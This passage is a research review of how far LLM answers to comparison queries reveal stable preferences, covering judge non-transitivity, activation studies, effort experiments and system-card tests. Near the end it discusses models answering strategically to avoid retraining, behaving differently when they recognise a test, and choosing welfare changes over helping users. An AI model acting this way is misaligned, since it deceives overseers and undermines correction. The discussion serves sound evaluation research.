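Inconsistent comparisons matter in practice when a language model ranks other models. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their replies to those of one fixed baseline. This method assumes that the choice of baseline doesn't affect the order. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 20 chatbots and two OpenAI models as judges.

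For individual instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's judgements of three chatbots violated transitivity in 4% to 8% of cases, most often when the chatbots were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo violated it in 21% to 23% of cases, close to the 25% expected from random answers. Order effects explain much of this, since the order of the replies changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences for over 96% of instructions. But they don't explain all of it, because GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even when all three of its preferences were the same in both orders. Asking for reasoning before the verdict weakened the order effects but led to more cycles.

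GPT-4-Turbo's preferences between chatbots, averaged over all instructions and both orders, contained no majority cycles, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo was also one of the chatbots compared. It won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, so the two should have done equally well against any third chatbot, but GPT-4-Turbo won 72% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o won 68%. This four-point difference could be partly due to chance. It could also arise with a perfectly consistent judge, because a win rate combines different kinds of task, each with its own ranking of the chatbots. For example, one chatbot may be better at coding and another at giving advice.

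Xu and colleagues then used each of the 20 chatbots in turn as the baseline, which gave 20 leaderboards. Only 20% of the chatbots had the same rank on all of them. On average, 61% had the same rank on a given pair of leaderboards. Exact rank is a strict standard, since two nearly equal chatbots that trade places both count as having moved.

Unequal noise is enough to cause such changes. In the example with means of 1, 0.9 and 0, suppose A and B are chatbots and C is the baseline. B almost always beats C, while A beats C only 63% of the time, so B ranks first. If a stronger baseline replaces C, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, A beats it 37% of the time and B almost never does, so A ranks first. An erratic chatbot, whose replies range from excellent to terrible, can therefore rank higher against a strong baseline than against a weak one.

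As a remedy, Xu and colleagues compared every chatbot with every other and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. With a correction for reply length, the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.950 to 0.964. Kendall's correlation, another measure of agreement, rose from 0.821 to 0.863, which means that 13 of the 190 pairs of chatbots were in the wrong order, down from 17. The improvement is modest, and both judges date from 2023, so newer ones may need the remedy less. A full tournament averages each chatbot's results over many opponents, so the ranking no longer depends on one baseline. It still depends on which chatbots take part, and the judge can still be inconsistent.

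## What the answers show about a model that cannot be inspected

A scale that passes the consistency tests can predict a model's answers to further questions of the same kind. Researchers usually want a stronger conclusion, such as that the model values one outcome above another in everything it does. If they can't access the model's weights, they have to argue for this from its answers alone, and each step of the argument needs its own evidence.

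### The steps from answers to a judgement

Here, a model holds a judgement if some lasting feature of its weights affects both its answers to comparison queries and its other behaviour on the same matter. The usual argument that a model holds a judgement has five steps.

| Step | Evidence it needs | What else could explain that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The answers repeat | Many draws in separate conversations, in both orders | A temperature near zero |
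| A fitted scale predicts unseen comparisons | High accuracy on random held-out pairs | A simple rule, such as "choose the larger number" |
| The scale survives rewording | Similar scores across paraphrases, labels and languages | A trained way of answering such questions |
| The scale predicts other behaviour | A link to conduct outside comparison queries, with a control showing that this conduct can change | The same instructions in both settings |
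| The model holds the judgement | Internal measurements, or tests on which rival explanations predict different results | A rival that nobody has thought of |

Repetition, prediction and rewording mainly test reliability. A model that always gave the answers its developer's press office would give could pass all three tests, and the scale fitted to its answers would accurately describe the press office's views. Passing also doesn't show that the answers reflect a single judgement, since a mixture of rankings can produce stable averages.

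Tests that reword a question need care because the new wording may also describe a different situation. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average language model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium option when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal one raised the rate by 248%. People also have good reason to spend more on a treat, so this increase doesn't show that the preference is unstable. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised the rate by 36%. This effect is smaller but harder to justify, because the money buys the same thing either way.

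### Why different internals can give the same choices

Suppose that three models compare the populations of 50 cities. One compares population figures it has learned, another chooses the city whose name is more common in its training text, and the third uses a published ranking it has memorised. If the larger cities are also the more famous ones, all three models give the same answers. They get the same latent scores and held-out accuracy, and further comparisons of these cities will not distinguish them. Comparing a large but obscure city with a small but famous one might, but the researcher must first think of the rival explanation.

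The mathematics of a single-token answer shows how much the choice leaves open. Let $h$ be the list of activations from which the model computes its next token. The logit gap between the two answers is

$$z_A - z_B = (w_A - w_B) \cdot h$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are fixed lists of weights for the two tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, $h$ contains 4,096 numbers, but the gap depends on only one weighted sum of them. One could change $h$ in 4,095 independent directions without affecting the gap. Other questions constrain other combinations, but many different computations in earlier layers could still lead to the same $h$.

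Similarity maps have the same limitation, since rotating all of a model's activations would not change the map. Du and colleagues could name most of the dimensions in GPT-3.5's answers, but without access to its activations they could not check whether the model uses those dimensions.

### Checking answers against the activations of open models

Open weights allow a direct test of how much a model's answers reveal. *From Associations to Activations* gave eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters two tasks on 5,000 common English nouns. In the forced-choice task, a model received a cue word and 16 candidates, and picked the two candidates most closely related to the cue. This is a comparison query but not a triplet. For each cue, the researchers split the other 4,999 nouns into 313 lists, so each noun appeared once as a candidate. In the free-association task, the model wrote five words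 it associated with the cue, in each of 126 runs per cue.

They counted two cues as similar if a model tended to give the same responses to both. For example, "ship" and "boat" would be similar if the model picked "harbour" and "captain" for both. They then compared these similarities with the similarities between the model's activations for the same words, using 500,000 pairs. The table gives the average correlation over all models, layers and ways of extracting the activations. BERT and FastText are older language systems that serve as baselines.

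| Source of the similarities | Correlation with the model's activations |
|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models, averaged | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Both tasks gave about 630 responses per cue, so forced choice did not do better because it had more data. The researchers attribute its advantage to the fixed candidates, which let them compare responses to different cues directly. When a model can write any word, two related cues may share few responses. The weak result for free association is therefore due more to the task than to the model.

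A correlation of 0.43 is still modest, corresponding to about 18% of the variance. When the researchers listed each word's five nearest neighbours, the lists from forced choice and from activations shared only one word on average. The correlation also depends on the text used to obtain the activations. It was 0.35 when they averaged over ordinary sentences containing the word and 0.46 when they used the task prompts, so a model doesn't have a single internal measure of similarity for the answers to match.

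In the more demanding test, the researchers checked whether a model's answers reveal anything specific to that model. They predicted similarities between words not used for fitting. With FastText, BERT and the other models' activations as predictors, the average $R^2$ was 0.569. Adding forced choice raised it by 0.022 on average, and adding free association raised it by 0.002. Forced choice therefore contains some information about the individual model, but most of what it recovers is common to all eight.

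*Cat, Rat, Meow* studied 32 open models using 2,539 anchored triplets of words, each judged by at least 17 people. It derived two choices from the instruction-tuned models. The internal choice was the option whose activations were closer to the anchor's, and the other was the model's written reply. The table shows how often each choice matched the majority of people.

| Instruction-tuned model | Internal choice | Written reply |
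|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 80% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 80% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 79% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82% | 83% |

Individual people agreed with the majority 82% of the time, so the activations of even tiny models matched the majority about as well as a typical person did. Yet the replies of the two smallest models were no better than chance. Invalid replies explain little of this, as they made up 4% of cases for the small Qwen model and 1% for the small Llama. A model can thus have the relevant information without using it to answer, so poor answers are weak evidence of missing knowledge.

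The match in the larger models is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the replies follow the activations. The scores for the activations come from whichever layer did best, which inflates them. The study also compared the replies and the activation-based choices with people's choices, but not with each other. If each matches people on 82% of the triplets, the two could still differ on up to 36% of them.

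### Whether these results carry over to closed models

*From Associations to Activations* argues that the forced-choice method applies "in principle" to closed models. The procedure works on them because it needs only text, but the correlation might differ. The eight models tested were small by current standards, and the test used common nouns, on which developers have little reason to train a particular answer. A match on nouns is weak evidence that a closed model's choices between political outcomes reflect its internals.

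Given the strong result for the other models' activations, a researcher could predict a closed model's noun similarities better by averaging open models than by asking it 1.5 million questions, if the closed model resembles open ones as closely as they resemble each other. Nobody outside the company can check whether it does. The answers also added least about how a model differs from others, and the most interesting claims about a closed model usually concern those differences.

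*Cat, Rat, Meow* reports a trend that suggests larger models may give more faithful answers. On sensitive subjects, however, greater ability could make answers less faithful, because a capable model can follow a trained policy about what to say more reliably than a weak one can. Tests on uncontroversial words can't show which effect is stronger.

### What text leaves out

When a provider returns only text, without token probabilities, a large change in a strong preference can go unnoticed. Suppose that rewording a question lowers the logit gap between two answers from 6 to 4. At a temperature of 1, the rate of the preferred answer falls from 99.8% to 98.2%. In a hundred draws, the researcher would expect about zero opposite answers with the old wording and two with the new, too small a difference to detect. The scale would seem unchanged even though the gap had shrunk by a third. Estimating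 a gap of 6 with a standard error of 0.2 would take about 10,000 draws.

Access to the logits of every token reveals much more than a text reply, which shows only the tokens the software drew. *From Associations to Activations* cites attacks that reconstruct components of a model from a provider's outputs, which it notes typically need logits or token probabilities. The formula for the logit gap suggests why. Each logit is a fixed weighted sum of the activations in $h$, so complete lists of logits from enough prompts reveal how many numbers $h$ contains. Even full logits would not show how earlier layers computed $h$.

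### Whether different tasks recover the same structure

If a model holds one set of similarity judgements, different ways of asking about similarity should produce roughly the same map. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this with three tasks, using 15 reptiles and amphibians and 15 tools. In the first task, respondents listed the features of each item, then judged which of the listed features applied to which items. In the second, they judged anchored triplets. In the third, they rated the similarity of pairs of items from 1 to 7.

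Dutch-speaking students in Belgium gave the human answers for the feature task, and online workers in the United States gave those for the triplet and rating tasks. The maps from the three tasks still agreed well, with a squared Procrustes correlation of 0.96 between features and triplets, 0.84 between features and ratings, and 0.72 between triplets and ratings. The table compares the maps from OpenAI's GPT-3 with the human ones.

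| GPT-3's task | Human features | Human triplets | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Triplets | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Ratings | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

GPT-3's maps agreed with each other less than the human maps did. Suresh and colleagues concluded that the model may lack a coherent conceptual "core". People seem to draw on the same core of knowledge in many tasks, but a language model computes its representation of each word from the surrounding text, so the structure of its representations may change with the task.

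The results support a narrower conclusion, because most of the disagreement came from the ratings. The map built from GPT-3's ratings accounted for less than half the variance in either of its other maps. Its feature and triplet maps agreed at 0.72, while the human maps agreed at 0.96 for the same two tasks and at 0.72 for triplets and ratings. GPT-3 may just have been bad at using a seven-point scale. The paper's closing discussion says that GPT-3's triplet map did not align well with human features, but the paper reports an agreement of 0.82 between them.

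The choice of items also makes agreement easy. Half the items are alive and half are not, so two maps that only separate reptiles from tools will match quite well. For GPT-3, the details within each group differed more between tasks than the division between the groups did.

The result is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3 is several generations old. Studdiford and colleagues still cited it in their 2025 steering study as evidence that the structure in language models varies with the task, but they did not repeat it. Their study of 77 models found comparable maps from anchored and odd-one-out questions. This is weaker evidence of a common structure than agreement between triplets and feature lists would be, because the two kinds of question are much more alike. No one seems to have published a repeat of all three tasks with a current model.

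### Whether preferences change the work a model does

Preferences between outcomes raise safety concerns mainly because they might guide what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, do better work when it leads to an outcome they prefer. They fitted a separate Thurstone scale to each model's choices in each of four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The 28 fits predicted between 88.9% and 100% of held-out choices, averaging 94.4%.

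The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described each task as a competition and included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each pair of entries in both orders without seeing the promise, for a total of 8,400 judged pairs.

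The table compares the results with three other changes to the prompt. It leaves out ties.

| Change to the prompt | Share of wins for the changed version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| An added appeal to do well | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful cause instead of no sponsor | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

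Preferred outcomes did not reliably improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the appeal to do well improved it in 25. The null result is persuasive because these controls show that the models could produce better work on the same tasks and that the judges could recognise it. Larger gaps in utility did not help, nor did letting the models reason before writing the essays. An improvement of a few percentage points remains possible, but would be much smaller than the effect of simply asking for more effort.

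Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that preferences act as incentives. This follows from their results, but it doesn't make the choices meaningless. Developers train models to do good work for everyone, so a model might write equally well for any prize even if it prefers some prizes to others. The models may also have treated the promise as fiction. They did worse work for harmful causes, which suggests that they did not ignore the promise completely, although the prompts in that comparison also differed in whether they mentioned a sponsor.

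High held-out accuracy is also less impressive in this study because three of the four domains combined a group with a number saved, such as 1,000 people or 60 giant pandas. A rule of always choosing to save the larger number could probably predict many of those choices without any ranking of religions, countries or species.

Preferences may predict other choices better than they predict effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their patterns of refusal but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Advice and refusals are also choices between options, so they are closer to the original questions than task performance is.

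Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) found a similar gap in a study of strategic games, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They estimated how much weight models gave to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment, once with 15 standard tests from economics and psychology and again with three games. The games involved contributing to a public good, averting a shared risk, and using a resource that several players depend on.

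Play is hard to interpret because a model may cooperate out of concern for the other player, in the hope of getting something back, or because it misjudges what that player will do. Abels and colleagues therefore fitted preferences together with other influences on choice, including how heavily a model discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one step ahead, and whether it tends to repeat its last move. Preferences from the standard tests did not consistently predict play in the games, but behavioural models fitted to one game retained some predictive value in the others.

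This transfer suggests that something stable influences how each model plays, but it needn't be the model's own preference. Each model played under prompts describing one of 24 personas with given priorities. A model with no priorities of its own would produce the same transfer if it interpreted "you care about the environment" the same way in two games.

### Task preferences in Anthropic's system cards

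A model's developer can compare its choices with its conduct and activations, even if the model is closed to everyone else. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model, describes several such tests. In one, Anthropic showed the model pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600, most of them based on real usage, and asked it to complete whichever it preferred. The pairings came from 50 rounds of a Swiss tournament, and Anthropic converted the choices into Elo ratings. If every task appeared once per round, the model made 90,000 comparisons, or 1.4% of all possible pairs.

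Helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty, as scored by another language model, best predicted the ratings. The ranking stayed fairly similar when the question was framed differently, correlating at 0.73 to 0.89 with rankings from four other versions, such as which task seemed most enjoyable. The correlation was only 0.48 when Anthropic asked which task seemed most helpful, so the model was not simply ranking tasks by helpfulness.

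A second test shows that a model's preference can be consistent across paraphrases and still depend on the context of the question. The model chose between a change that would benefit its own welfare and a small way of helping a user, such as saving someone several hours. Anthropic asked each question 30 times with different wordings and orders, and the answer disagreed with the majority only 8% of the time. Yet the model chose the welfare change 59% of the time when the question was neutral, and 83% when the prompt said that it came from Anthropic's model welfare team. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 47% to 80%, and to 90% when the prompt added that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare.

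Anthropic also measured activations associated with different emotions just before each model began a task. In all four models tested, activations for high-arousal emotions were stronger before tasks with higher Elo ratings, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.43. The correlation between Elo rating and how pleasant the emotions were ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. The models' choices were therefore related to their internal activations, but not consistently to those for positive emotions. Someone who saw only the answers could easily have assumed that the models preferred pleasant tasks.

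Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation, compared what the model said it preferred with what it chose to do, using two earlier versions of the model. The model's reports about which tasks it prefers were largely consistent, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted which ones it would choose to perform. It tended to report a preference for creative and complex tasks but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that the model preferred difficult tasks, especially as Anthropic's test also asked it to do the task it chose. Differences in model version, tasks or prompts could explain the conflict, but it isn't possible to tell which from the summary in the system card.

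Eleos also found that the model wrote cheerful corporate prose without protest when instructed to, but often declined when told that the user didn't care whether it did. Anthropic's standard comparison told the model that the choice was entirely up to it. In ordinary use, someone usually wants a particular task done, so even a real preference for another task may have little effect on what the model does.

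Preferences also change between releases. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic reports that the model prefers creative and narrative tasks more strongly than Claude Opus 4.8 does. Later that month, it described Claude Sonnet 5 as more willing than earlier models to trade helpfulness for changes focused on its welfare. So a scale fitted to one model may not describe its successor.

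### Consistent answers that mislead

Training can make a model's answers consistent even if they have no link to its other behaviour. If developers train a model on how to answer questions about itself, its answers should agree across many wordings because they all come from the same training. Eleos found that Mythos Preview's reports closely matched the section on "Claude's nature" in the constitution, a document that Anthropic uses in training. Anthropic also traced the model's frequent expressions of uncertainty about its experiences to particular training examples, many of which concerned its character and its uncertainty about consciousness. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that Claude Opus 4.7 likewise answers questions about its welfare as if it had learned how to answer them.

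An answer that a model was trained to give may still be true. Training could have changed the model's preferences along with its description of them, just as a person can learn both to value honesty and to say so. It could also have changed only the description, and the two cases can produce identical replies to comparison queries. A trained style of answering may make a model appear to have preferences it lacks, or it may hide preferences the model does have. Hidden preferences are one possible reason for the neutral answers in *Mind the Gap*.

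It is harder to detect when a model recognises a test. A request to choose between two unrelated outcomes and reply with one letter looks very different from ordinary use. If a model answers differently when a prompt looks like an evaluation, this affects the fitted and held-out comparisons equally, so held-out accuracy stays high. The effect of mentioning the welfare team shows that information about who is asking can change the answers, but it doesn't prove that the model recognised a test.

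The most serious case would be strategic answering, in which a model ranks outcomes as it predicts its developer would want, in order to avoid retraining. Its answers would fit a single scale and stay the same when the questions were repeated or translated. The scale would even predict the model's conduct wherever the developer seemed to be watching. The studies of comparison queries described here were not designed to detect strategic answering. The possibility deserves a test, because Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier experiments in which models' behaviour shifted in goal-directed or misaligned ways under some training and deployment conditions.

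One such test would place the same choice in ordinary work. For example, an agent might have two pending jobs, time for only one, and instructions that don't mention preferences. The researcher would count how often it completes each job over many trials, listing the jobs in both orders, and compare the rates with its answers to the direct question. A large difference would show that the direct question doesn't measure what the agent does at work, but not whether the cause was training, recognition of the test or strategy. Agreement would be better evidence of a stable preference, if the agent had no sign that the work was a test. Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states, which only those with access to its activations can do.
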